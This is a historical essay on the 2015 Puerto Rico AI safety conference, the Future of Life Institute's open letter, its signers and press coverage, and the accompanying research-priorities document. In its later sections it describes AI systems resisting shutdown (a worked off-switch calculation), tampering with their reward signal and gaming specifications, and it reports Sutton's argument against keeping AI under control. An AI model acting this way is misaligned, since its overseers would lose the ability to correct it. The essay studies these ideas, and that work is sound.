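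| Academic AI researchers | University researchers and doctoral students working on AI or machine learning | 19 |
| Company AI researchers | Researchers and founders at companies building AI or machine-learning systems | 11 |
| Economists and lawyers | People who study the economic effects of technology, and people who teach or practise law | 8 |
| Investors and other business people | Investors, executives, entrepreneurs and software developers outside AI research | 10 |
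| Others | Philosophers, scientists from other fields, a novelist, and staff of other non-profits | 10 |

Thirty of the 77 participants in Puerto Rico were AI researchers from universities and companies, whereas nearly everyone on the 2009 panel was an AI researcher. A quarter of the Puerto Rico participants had founded or worked for an organisation devoted to existential risk or AI safety. That share excludes three borderline cases: Richard Mallah, a company researcher who helped the Future of Life Institute run the conference; Michael Vassar, a former head of the Singularity Institute; and Robin Hanson, an economist who was an unpaid or part-time research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute.

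The 30 AI researchers were not typical of their field either. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, had long been interested in building systems that reliably learn human values, and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had written a book called *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven people on the list, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Attendance was by invitation, and the institute did not publish the names of people who declined, so outsiders cannot tell how many sceptics it invited.

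Five of the 25 panellists of 2009 are on the list: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. Dietterich was by then the president of AAAI. All five also appear in the conference's group photograph, which helps confirm that they attended, since the list is not a perfect record. The photograph's caption names seven people who are not on the list, among them the writer Sam Harris, and omits five who are. Horvitz and Norvig are missing from both the list and the caption, so they probably helped to plan the conference without travelling to it. McAllester, the panellist who had expected an intelligence explosion, is also missing from both.

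Several people whose absence had weakened the 2009 study came to Puerto Rico. Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were there to defend their own arguments. Wendell Wallach, who had complained in 2009 that AAAI had included nobody from machine ethics, also attended.

### The programme

The organisers planned five three-hour sessions and left time on Saturday and Sunday for small groups to talk on the beach. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion. Saturday morning was an overview, with one talk on each of the conference's four themes. Calo spoke on law, Brynjolfsson on economics, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta on human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

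The economics session that afternoon was about how to get the most from AI while limiting the harm to workers. Andrew McAfee of MIT, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford gave the talks. Monday morning's session on law and ethics covered liability, military systems and "criminal AI". The organisers' programme gave the example of self-driving cars that halve the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, for which the makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. Dietterich was on the panel for this session. The 2009 panel had discussed many of the same topics in its subgroups on ethics and law and on shorter-term challenges, so two of the four themes would have been familiar to its members.

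The other two sessions went further than the 2009 panel had. On Sunday morning, Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of Vicarious discussed whether anyone would create human-level AI, when, and by what method. The panel's interim report had given no dates. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Legg, Shanahan, Vinge and Yudkowsky joined them for the discussion.

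The afternoon session was billed as a debate on whether an intelligence explosion would happen, but most of the questions listed under its title took one as given. The first, which began "If an intelligence explosion happens", was about the likely outcomes, and the next was about what people could do now to make a good outcome more probable. Others were about containment and whether "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, was feasible. A sceptic can answer all of these without conceding that an explosion is likely. In 2009 McAllester's subgroup had considered the likelihood itself, and the panel's overall scepticism was an answer to that question. The two meetings could therefore have reached their different conclusions even if everyone at both had held the same beliefs.

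### Russell on control as part of AI research

Russell's talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, made the fullest case for changing what AI researchers worked on. He asked what would happen if the field succeeded in its aims, and suggested that few AI researchers had thought about it. He imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying automatically that it was out of the office. He also quoted Good's line about the last invention without its condition that the machine be docile, although most of the talk was about how to meet that condition.

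Russell saw the danger as a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. Competent decisions and an internet connection would be enough for it to do harm, without malice or an army of robots. If its designers leave some human values out of its goal, the best plan for reaching the goal will often push the things they left out to extremes. Tallinn explained this with one of Russell's examples. A self-driving car told only to arrive as quickly as possible would deliver its passengers covered in vomit and chased by police helicopters. Making it obey the speed limit would not help much, since it could still accelerate and brake as hard as possible.

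Russell, who co-wrote the field's main textbook, added essentially the argument Omohundro made in 2008, that nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. The interim report had left this argument unanswered. Russell's audience included the presidents of both leading AI societies.

Russell conceded that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent. But he argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict, and that a non-negligible chance of one in the medium term was reason enough to begin work. He recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

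The Rutherford story shows that an expert can be badly wrong, but it is a single case, and Russell chose it because of how it ended. Herbert Simon's forecast about chess was wrong in the opposite direction. But Russell's argument does not depend on breakthroughs being likely. He also thought that standards and regulations take a long time to develop and that commercial and military momentum would make control harder later. Someone who had agreed in 2009 that radical outcomes were unlikely, but not practically impossible, could accept all of this.

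Russell wanted researchers to aim for AI that is "provably beneficial", and he went through several ways of making it safe:

- **Sealing the system off.** Its makers could not seal it off completely, since they would want some use from it.
- **Building a machine that only answers questions.** A very capable one might still need something like an agent inside it to direct its computations.
- **Asking a superintelligent verifier to check each new design.** This would help only if checking a design is easier than making equally good decisions oneself.
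- **Learning human values from behaviour.** In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve. If it remains unsure about their preferences and dislikes risk, it should explore cautiously.

Russell admitted that the last approach is obviously difficult because people are inconsistent and weak-willed and disagree about values. But machines would have a vast record of human behaviour to learn from, and companies would need such methods anyway for less intelligent systems that work around people. None of this required stopping AI research. He compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion scientists regard as part of their job, and called for "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself".

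The 2009 panel had recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so Russell's emphasis on proof was not entirely new. He added an explanation of why a system that meets its specification perfectly might still be dangerous.

### Human-level AI and whether to control it

Sutton was much more confident about human-level AI than the 2009 panel had been, at least in public. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he offered an educated guess of a 25% chance that people would create it by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that they never would. His main reason for optimism was that general methods using huge amounts of computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human ideas, in chess, Go, language and vision. He extended the recent trend in computer Go to project that a program would become world champion in 2025. This was too cautious, as DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee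 Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

But Sutton rejected the project that Russell and Tallinn were promoting. He thought keeping highly intelligent machines under human control would amount to slavery, which he considered wrong and likely to fail, since superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work", he wrote on one slide. His first piece of advice was to "lose your sense of entitlement". He wanted people to share power with AI systems, through laws and institutions that would help the two live together, and he accepted that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important.

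Sutton's talk shows that not every participant who expected powerful AI feared it. He expected it within most people's lifetimes and thought that trying to prevent a loss of control was itself the danger. His answer has a large gap, because laws and institutions may not restrain machines far more capable than the people who enforce them. Russell's approach also does not obviously fit Sutton's definition of slavery, because a slave works against its will and Russell hoped to build machines whose goals would match people's.

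In *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell, who had sat on the 2009 panel, talked about the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program he was building that had been reading the web around the clock since January 2010. By the time of the conference it had collected about 90 million candidate beliefs and learned rules such as that an athlete who plays for a team probably plays that team's sport. It still could not understand individual sentences deeply, and it had no grasp of time and no goals. Mitchell nevertheless considered this kind of long, varied education a good path to "strong AI", and he planned to give later versions goals and self-directed activity.

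Mitchell's slides don't mention risk, but we can infer little about his opinion from this, because the organisers had asked morning speakers to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics until the afternoon. The slides do show that a panellist was now willing to discuss a route to human-level AI in front of his colleagues, which the interim report had avoided.

In the afternoon, Bostrom's *The Road Ahead* presented the combined results of four surveys, in which the median expert gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, the same year Sutton gave. Bostrom distinguished three speeds for the later transition to superintelligence: minutes to days, months to years, and decades to centuries. He thought the transition might be rather fast, and that things could easily go wrong in ways that are not obvious. He also proposed the principle that people should develop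 superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, though companies could still earn money from their work along the way.

Much of Bostrom's advice was about building a profession. He wanted theoretical progress on control, closer collaboration between AI developers and safety researchers, and a supply of safety experts whom companies could hire if they were aware enough of the risks to want them. He listed the institutions that would need support over the next two years, including his own and the three other safety organisations that had sent people to the conference. He was an advocate asking for resources, so his talk was not a neutral summary of expert opinion.

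Tallinn told safety researchers to write code and build formal models, so that others would stop mistaking their work for "post-modernist babbling". He asked AI researchers to give up several weak replies, especially that people have always predicted the end of the world and always been wrong. He pointed out that physicists in the Manhattan Project had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody should confuse such work with religious prophecy. This is a good answer to people who refuse to examine the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is correct. The physicists also had equations for their problem, which nobody had for superintelligence.

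### The sceptics who attended

In her review of the year for the institute's newsletter, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the open letter by the end. These claims do not show that the conference converted most of its attendees, because the first is about the whole field and the second is about some 80 invited guests, many of whom had worked on safety for years. Tallinn also thanked the signers in his talk on Sunday, with a session still to come, so the letter cannot simply have recorded what people had concluded by Monday.

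Boden is the clearest example of a participant who remained a sceptic. In *Human-level AI* (Boden, 2015), a public lecture for the Cambridge centre five months after Puerto Rico, she argued that human-level AI was not on the horizon and might never arrive, in which case there would be no singularity. One obstacle was relevance, the problem of getting a machine to recognise which of the things it knows matter to the task. Another was computer vision, although Selman had told the conference that machine perception was finally starting to work.

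Yet Boden was pleased that the subject had attracted so much attention. She thought worries about an "illusory" singularity had alerted AI researchers to real dangers, including unemployment, computer companions and autonomous military robots. Her position was close to that of the 2009 interim report, except that Horvitz and Selman had wanted to correct the popular fear, while Boden thought it had been useful.

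Hanson, who spoke on the economics panel, said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would understand the problem better later, and that money spent early would not be available then. He thought anyone who wanted to spend it early needed a compelling reason, and he had not heard one. Russell had given the opposite advice in San Juan, arguing that control would become harder the longer people waited.

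## The open letter and the people who signed it

Russell's advice to begin early is also the practical message of the open letter. The Future of Life Institute published the four-paragraph letter, titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January 2015, six days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Russell drafted it and was the first to sign, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), and Selman contributed to it.

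### The letter's argument

Russell began by describing the state of the field. For about twenty years AI researchers had focused on building agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. They had come to think of intelligence as the ability to make good decisions, plans and inferences, and had adopted methods from statistics and decision theory that they could share with neighbouring fields. These shared methods, together with more data and faster computers, had led to "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles, translation, walking robots and question answering.

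According to the letter, once a system is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so companies invest more in research, which leads to further improvements. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion also depended on a feedback loop, but one in which machines do the research, rather than people working for profit. The letter accordingly draws a modest conclusion, that there is "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and that its effects on society will probably grow. Selman had gone further at the conference, where one of his slides described progress as apparently "accelerating dramatically".

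According to the letter, the potential benefits are huge because everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence. Nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, but an end to disease and poverty is imaginable. Vinge had drawn a much darker conclusion from similar unpredictability in 1993.

Russell argued that AI could do so much good that people should study how to obtain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". AI researchers had mostly developed techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", such as planning programs that work equally well for any goal. He wanted them to also work on making systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

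This does not quite follow from the earlier steps. Companies already have good commercial reasons to sell systems that do what their customers want, so the argument needs to explain why ordinary product development would not be enough. Russell had explained this in San Juan with the example of a machine that pursues its stated goal at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention. He left the explanation out of the letter, where the only hint of it is the remark about neutral techniques.

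The aim is also very broad, covering both a lending program that breaks privacy law and a superintelligence that will not let anyone switch it off. Someone worried about either could sign, even if they thought the other ridiculous.

In the letter, Russell asked only for more research, not for a ban, pause or regulation, and referred readers to the attached priorities document for examples. The letter mentions no catastrophe and gives no probabilities or timelines. The words "risk", "danger" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it, and "control" occurs only in "control theory", a branch of engineering.

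He also presented the 2009 panel as a forerunner, writing that "such considerations" had motivated it, by which he meant that progress had made it timely to work on the benefits of AI as well as its capabilities. This is generous to the panel, since Horvitz and Selman had presented it partly as a reply to non-experts. The letter omits the panel's scepticism but does not contradict it, so Horvitz and Selman, who are listed among the signers as the panel's co-chairs, could sign without retracting anything.

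### The growth and order of the list

On the day the letter was published, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. It used the description loosely, since its examples included Hawking and Musk. The next day, The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 scientists, academics and entrepreneurs. The popular-science site IFLScience soon reported well over a thousand signatories and noted that anyone could sign. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) later put the count at over 6,000.

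*AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly, reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter 2015 issue. By then, nearly 7,000 people had signed the open letter. The Future of Life Institute gives the number as "over 8,000" in the text of its page, but the page's counter shows 11,251, probably because the text is older.

Readers can learn little about AI researchers from these totals. The magazine's editor mentioned "many AAAI Fellows" among the signers, but also teachers, students, artists, futurists and filmmakers, and gave no breakdown. The Future of Life Institute verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and reviews the names on its letters. These checks should remove most fake names, but they do not test expertise.

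The institute did count researchers separately from other signers for a different letter, a July 2015 call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduced the institute's figures of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 others, which means researchers were about 15% of the signers. They may have made up a larger share of the signers of the January letter, which was more technical, but there is no comparable figure for it.

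*AI Magazine* printed the names of 112 early signatories. About half worked on AI, judging by their descriptions, and another 21 had founded or worked for the four existential-risk and AI-safety organisations that sent people to Puerto Rico. The first 35 signatories listed are nearly all AI researchers and heads of AI companies. Russell comes first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi, then the three founders of DeepMind and the two founders of Vicarious. The magazine credits the letter to these ten people (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015). Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers most closely associated with deep learning, are 11th to 13th. Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th.

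The organisers probably arranged at least part of the list of signatories, putting the AI researchers at the top. The magazine's editor says the names appear in the order people signed, but five people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute appear one after another, and soon afterwards come four in a row from the Future of Humanity Institute. If the organisers did arrange the names, a high place reflects how much they wanted to display someone's support rather than how keen that person was to sign.

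### The 2009 panellists on the list

Eight of the 25 panellists are among the 112 early signers. All eight come within the first 70 names.

| Panellist | Place on the list | In the 2009 Asilomar photograph | Part in the Puerto Rico conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich | 2 | Yes | Attended |
| Eric Horvitz | 3 | Yes | Scientific committee |
| Bart Selman | 4 | Yes | Scientific committee; attended |
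| Oren Etzioni | 15 | No | None known |
| Tom Mitchell | 19 | Yes | Attended |
| David Parkes | 23 | Yes | Attended |
| Margaret Boden | 42 | Yes | Attended |
| Alan Mackworth | 70 | No | None known |

A third of the panel signed early, but the last column matters more than that total because early signing seems to have depended heavily on contact with the organisers. All six panellists who attended or helped to organise the conference signed. Of the 18 others still alive (David Waltz had died in 2012), only Etzioni and Mackworth signed early. The institute did not publish the names of those it approached.

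Eight is also a minimum, because others may be among the thousands who signed later. Absence from the early list doesn't imply opposition, either. Manuela Veloso is not on it, but by that summer she was receiving a research grant from the institute, according to its summer newsletter (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Barbara Grosz is also not on it, but she signed the weapons letter in July.

The most surprising absence from the early list of signatories is David McAllester, who had told Lance Fortnow in 2009 that the singularity would definitely happen. Etzioni did sign, though he thought the popular fear of AI was wrong. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) quotes his objection that this fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that a computer would not acquire goals and a will of its own just by being very capable. Omohundro's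 argument does not depend on a machine having its own goals, since a machine can resist interference while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Anyone who used the early list to sort the panel into worried and unworried members would have wrongly counted Etzioni as worried and McAllester as unworried.

The same article quoted the panellist Andrew Ng as saying that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Ng's doubts are similar to Etzioni's, but of the two, only Etzioni is among the early signers.

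Several critics of the 2009 study also signed. Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky are on the early list, along with Itamar Arel and Wendell Wallach. They could sign the same letter as Horvitz and Selman because it did not mention the points they disagreed about.

### How newspapers turned the letter into a warning

*AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the institute's own announcement, emphasised leading AI researchers from universities and industry. Many journalists focused on Hawking and Musk instead. Musk had called AI probably our biggest existential threat in October 2014, and Hawking had told the BBC that December that full AI could end the human race. Journalists could readily quote these warnings, which were far more exciting than anything in the letter.

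In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a story for the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that might enslave humanity, though only decades from now. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI "does not grow beyond humanity's control", but it contains no such pledge. In *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), the news agency AFP said the letter raised concerns about indiscriminate weapons, the liabilities of driverless cars and losing control of AI systems, but the letter mentions none of these. AFP had probably conflated the letter with the priorities document, which does discuss such topics.

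Some of the coverage was alarming mainly in its headlines. The Register opened its story with a joke about enslavement but then said the letter was considerably more upbeat than Hawking's and Musk's "Cassandra-like warnings". Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, written by one of the signers, explained that they were not calling for a ban on research. Local coverage could be quite accurate. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described the university's two signers as advocates of such research.

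The angriest response was Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and accused the BBC and CNET of inventing a panic without interviewing anybody who had worked on the letter. The article was right about the text, but it had to be updated when Musk announced $10 million for research that the institute would administer, and spoke of scenarios from which human civilisation would not recover. The update conceded that the article had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

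The institute existed to reduce existential risks, and some of its founders were seriously worried about AI. Journalists who inferred that the letter came from worried people were partly right, but they misreported its contents and attributed the worry to nearly everyone who signed it.

### How the signers explained themselves

Selman told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press while raising nearer-term concerns. His example was a mortgage company's software that digs too far into an applicant's data and breaks the law. He said that designers often give systems fairly general goals, and that it is reasonable to study how to stop a system from reaching them in a drastically unexpected way. He added that people could worry about an AI takeover, but it was "not that big of a worry for us".

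He did not rule out superintelligence, and he thought "a few people" should try to define the problem, as physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. But he doubted that more computing power would set off an explosive rise in ability, because the difficulty of a problem can grow faster than the resources available to solve it. He suggested that people who had spent 20 or 30 years in AI understood this better than newcomers. The interim report had no argument of this kind against Good's intelligence explosion, but he, one of the panel's chairs, was making one within days of signing the letter.

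On 26 January, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) took a similar tone, beginning with navigation, translation and medicine before mentioning fears that superintelligent systems might threaten humanity's survival. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that it was natural for new technologies to "generate new anxieties". In February, Dietterich listed the three biggest risks as software bugs, cyber-attacks and badly designed user interfaces, according to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015). He contrasted the careful checking these require with "apocalyptic doomsday scenarios". That summer he told a radio audience that "we will not let AI run the world", a statement of intent that leaves open how anyone would prevent it.

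Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and the 20th name on the list, explained why he had signed in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*. He thought that AI able to threaten society's future was probably some way off. He noted that researchers had been saying it was 30 or 40 years away for the last 30 or 40 years, and said he would still give the same answer. His more immediate concerns were unemployment and autonomous weapons. Robohub's *A responsible approach to artificial intelligence* (2015) reported that Ryan Calo, the law professor who had spoken in San Juan, mentioned discrimination against poor people and people of colour when he discussed the letter on the radio.

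Late in January, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) included interviews with four more early signers: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix of Vicarious. The writer had contacted them for another article and asked about superintelligence, not the letter, so their answers are better evidence of their opinions than of their reasons for signing. He concluded that Vicarious was doing nothing about superintelligence. One of the four said people in the field would be baffled if they could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse. LeCun called Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", and Bengio did not dismiss more distant dangers.

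LeCun became blunter. In a February 2016 post that he marked as not really serious, he wrote that he had often called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely". He thought it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser, who had signed the open letter as LeCun had, quoted and answered the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016).

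The signers Popular Science interviewed are not a fair sample, because the magazine chose them for their work on machine learning and its writer was openly hostile to the idea of superintelligence. Russell, Tallinn, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, and all four took loss of control very seriously. In December 2015, when a think tank accused leading AI researchers of Luddism, Russell and Tegmark replied in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* (2015) that their concern about increasingly powerful technologies was "common sense".

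### What a signature shows

The University of Georgia's newsletter called the letter "rather modest", and that modesty invites an objection. Almost everyone who builds AI wants it to do what people want, so researchers might have signed regardless of their views on superintelligence. If so, their signatures don't show that they agreed about risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of AI researchers were seriously worried about loss of control, and that 90% of the worried and 80% of the unworried would sign the letter if asked. Then 27% of the signers would be worried, hardly more than in the field as a whole. If the text had been stronger, and only 20% of the unworried would have signed it, the worried would make up 60% of the signers, and a signature would be much better evidence of worry. The institute has since published stronger texts. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence,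 for example, calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. An AI researcher who thought the danger imaginary would have little reason to sign that statement.

The usual reply is that the letter was meant to make the topic respectable to work on, not to poll researchers. Tallinn had been looking for reputational support since 2009, and the letter put the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI on the same list as Yudkowsky. A doctoral student who wanted to study AI safety could now show it to a doubtful supervisor. The mild wording helped, because a stronger letter would have lost the sceptics, whose names were especially useful. The text supports this reading, since Russell wrote of "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself", much as he had asked the conference to change how the field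 defined itself. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, told Popular Science that the purpose was to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build beneficial machines. That aim is compatible with the first, but it concerns the field's reputation with the public.

The reply is the better reading, but the objection is right that the signatures reveal very little about how likely the signers thought a disaster was. Still, the signers agreed that the research was "both important and timely" and that people could start on it at once, which someone could reasonably deny, as Robin Hanson later did. The letter also referred readers to the priorities document, which had a section on superintelligence, so the signers accepted that at least a little work on the subject belonged in AI research. In 2009 only some of the panellists had wanted to study intelligence explosions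 more closely.

Nobody put the panel's reassurance about radical outcomes into the letter, although Selman was telling a journalist much the same thing within the week.

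## The research agenda and the grants that followed

The open letter referred readers to a longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, for examples of the research it called for. Stuart Russell wrote the paper with Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thanked four members of the 2009 panel for feedback: Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman.

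Much of the document has nothing to do with superintelligence. It opens with questions in economics, law and ethics, such as which jobs machines will take over first, who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The rest covers computer science research, first on systems that already existed or soon would, and then on much more capable ones.

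### Four kinds of robustness

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark distinguished four kinds of research on making systems behave as intended. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't do things nobody wants ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means that people can still correct a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

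Verification was the most mature of the agenda's research areas. Engineers had already proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems such as robots are harder to verify because they operate in a world their designers only partly understand, whereas an ordinary program runs on a machine its author fully understands. One answer is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. A self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian it detects would pass this test even if it failed to detect others.

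Designers who don't know the environment in advance usually let the system learn, which makes proof even harder. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate will be at most ε". If δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, the designer can be 95% confident that the system will be wrong in at most 1% of cases. But these theorems mostly assume that the training examples and the later cases come independently from the same source, which would not be true of a car that learned to drive in California and was then sold in Norway. Even when the assumption holds, the theorems require a prohibitive number of examples.

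The near-term work on security and control would have been familiar to the 2009 panel. AI systems in important roles give attackers more targets, and attackers will probably use machine learning themselves, but defenders can also use it to detect intrusions and analyse malware. The agenda's research on control included how a car should return control to its driver, and when a person should approve a machine's decisions or only supervise them.

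### How a verified system can still go wrong

According to the section on validity, proof is not enough because a verification theorem shows only that if the environment satisfies the designer's assumptions, φ, the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements, ψ. For a car, φ might be that the road is dry and ψ that the car always stops within 40 metres.

Even when a theorem like this is correct, the car can still hurt somebody. If the road is icy, φ is false and the theorem guarantees nothing. On a dry road, the car can satisfy ψ and still injure its passengers by braking too violently, because ψ was a poor requirement. The two problems can also combine. A rule that the car must stay between the lane markings is sensible until roadworks make the markings wrong, and then following it is dangerous.

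Russell and Norvig's textbook has a simple example of a bad requirement. Someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. If there are 100 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that cleans the room once collects 100 grams, but one that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again can collect 1,000 grams in ten rounds and leave the floor no cleaner. Proving that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would therefore prove that it behaves in this useless way.

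The obvious remedy is to require a clean floor instead, but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed out that correct specifications are often harder to write than correct code. They added that nobody can prove a specification right, because a proof would need a separate formal definition of "beneficial", which doesn't exist. The open letter's requirement that AI systems do what people want is therefore much harder to meet than it sounds.

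### The long-term topics

The second half of the document is about systems that might learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most intellectual tasks. It uses the same four headings, but the problems are less familiar.

Under verification, the authors asked how anyone could verify a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Suppose a machine will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version acts safely. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the old one must establish that whatever the new one proves safe really is safe. If the new version's rules of proof contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. The old machine therefore has to prove that those rules are consistent. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove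 its own consistency, so the machine cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same rules. It could still approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. The authors did not know whether anyone could overcome this problem, or whether other methods of verification would run into it as well.

Under validity, they considered how to give a powerful system the right goals. Writing the goals out by hand looked hopeless. Even translating the law literally into a utility function was far beyond anyone's ability, and the result would work badly, because legislators expect people to apply laws with common sense and shared values. They thought a system might instead learn values by observing people, as Russell had proposed in San Juan. It would also need to learn concepts that still apply in circumstances very different from those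 in which it learned them.

In reinforcement learning, designers convey what they want only through a reward signal, and a sufficiently capable machine might earn more reward by controlling that signal than by doing the task. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compared this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people start to aim at it. A vacuum cleaner that controlled its reward signal, for example, could raise its score by changing the reading on its dirt gauge, without moving any dirt.

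In its section on control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes up Omohundro's argument that a machine may resist being switched off. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish its task, and it has a 90% chance of doing so if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises this to 90%, or to 88% if the effort involved takes away two percentage points. Either way, the system is more likely to succeed with the switch disabled, whatever its task is.

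The research agenda called a system "corrigible" if it does not resist correction, such as being switched off, and described research on such systems as useful and tractable. A designer could reward the system for being switched off, but it will still resist if the reward is too small and will try to get itself switched off if the reward is too large. If the reward exactly matches what the system expects from continuing to run, it gains nothing by disabling the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

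"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also suggested studying systems that have goals of limited scope or care much less about the distant future, since either trait might weaken the incentive to gather resources. For security, it proposed research on "containers" for systems whose goals nobody trusts. If no container can hold every kind of AI, it may be better to design a particular system and its container together.

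### What was new since 2009

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described their agenda as a "natural continuation" of the 2009 panel and similar efforts. The table compares the agenda with the panel's interim report.

| Topic | Interim report, 2009 | Priorities document, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying complex systems | Recommended in general terms | Detailed topics, including systems that learn or rewrite themselves |
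| Crime and cyber-attacks using AI | Recommended research before any evidence of such crime | Similar, with added work on protecting AI systems |
| Handing control between people and machines | Recommended | Recommended, with cars as a test case |
| Machines that explain their reasoning | Recommended | Absent |
| Machines that imitate emotion | Discussed | Absent |
| Liability and weapons | Discussed briefly | Discussed at length, including a possible weapons ban |
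| Jobs and inequality | Absent | Four groups of questions |
| Intelligence explosion | Some panellists wanted better definitions; overall scepticism | The 2009 passage in shortened form, with no estimate of likelihood |
| Giving machines the right goals | A review of existing work on rules for autonomous systems | A main long-term topic |
| Reward manipulation and resistance to shutdown | Absent | Main long-term topics |

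The claim of continuity holds up well for the near-term topics, and the older list is better in one respect because it included machines that explain their reasoning. The claim is weaker for the long-term topics. Horvitz and Selman did not consider that a system might do harm because it met its specification perfectly. They also did not discuss a machine with an incentive to prevent its own correction. In 2015 these became technical problems that researchers could start working on.

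Some of this material already existed in 2009, and several panellists had helped produce it. Andrew Ng had written a paper with Russell in 2000 on inferring a person's goals from behaviour. Diana Spears had published on assuring the behaviour of adaptive agents in 2006. Oren Etzioni, writing with Daniel Weld in 1994, had argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. The priorities document cites all three. Some panellists could therefore have written parts of the later agenda, and the two documents differ partly because the two groups set out to write different things.

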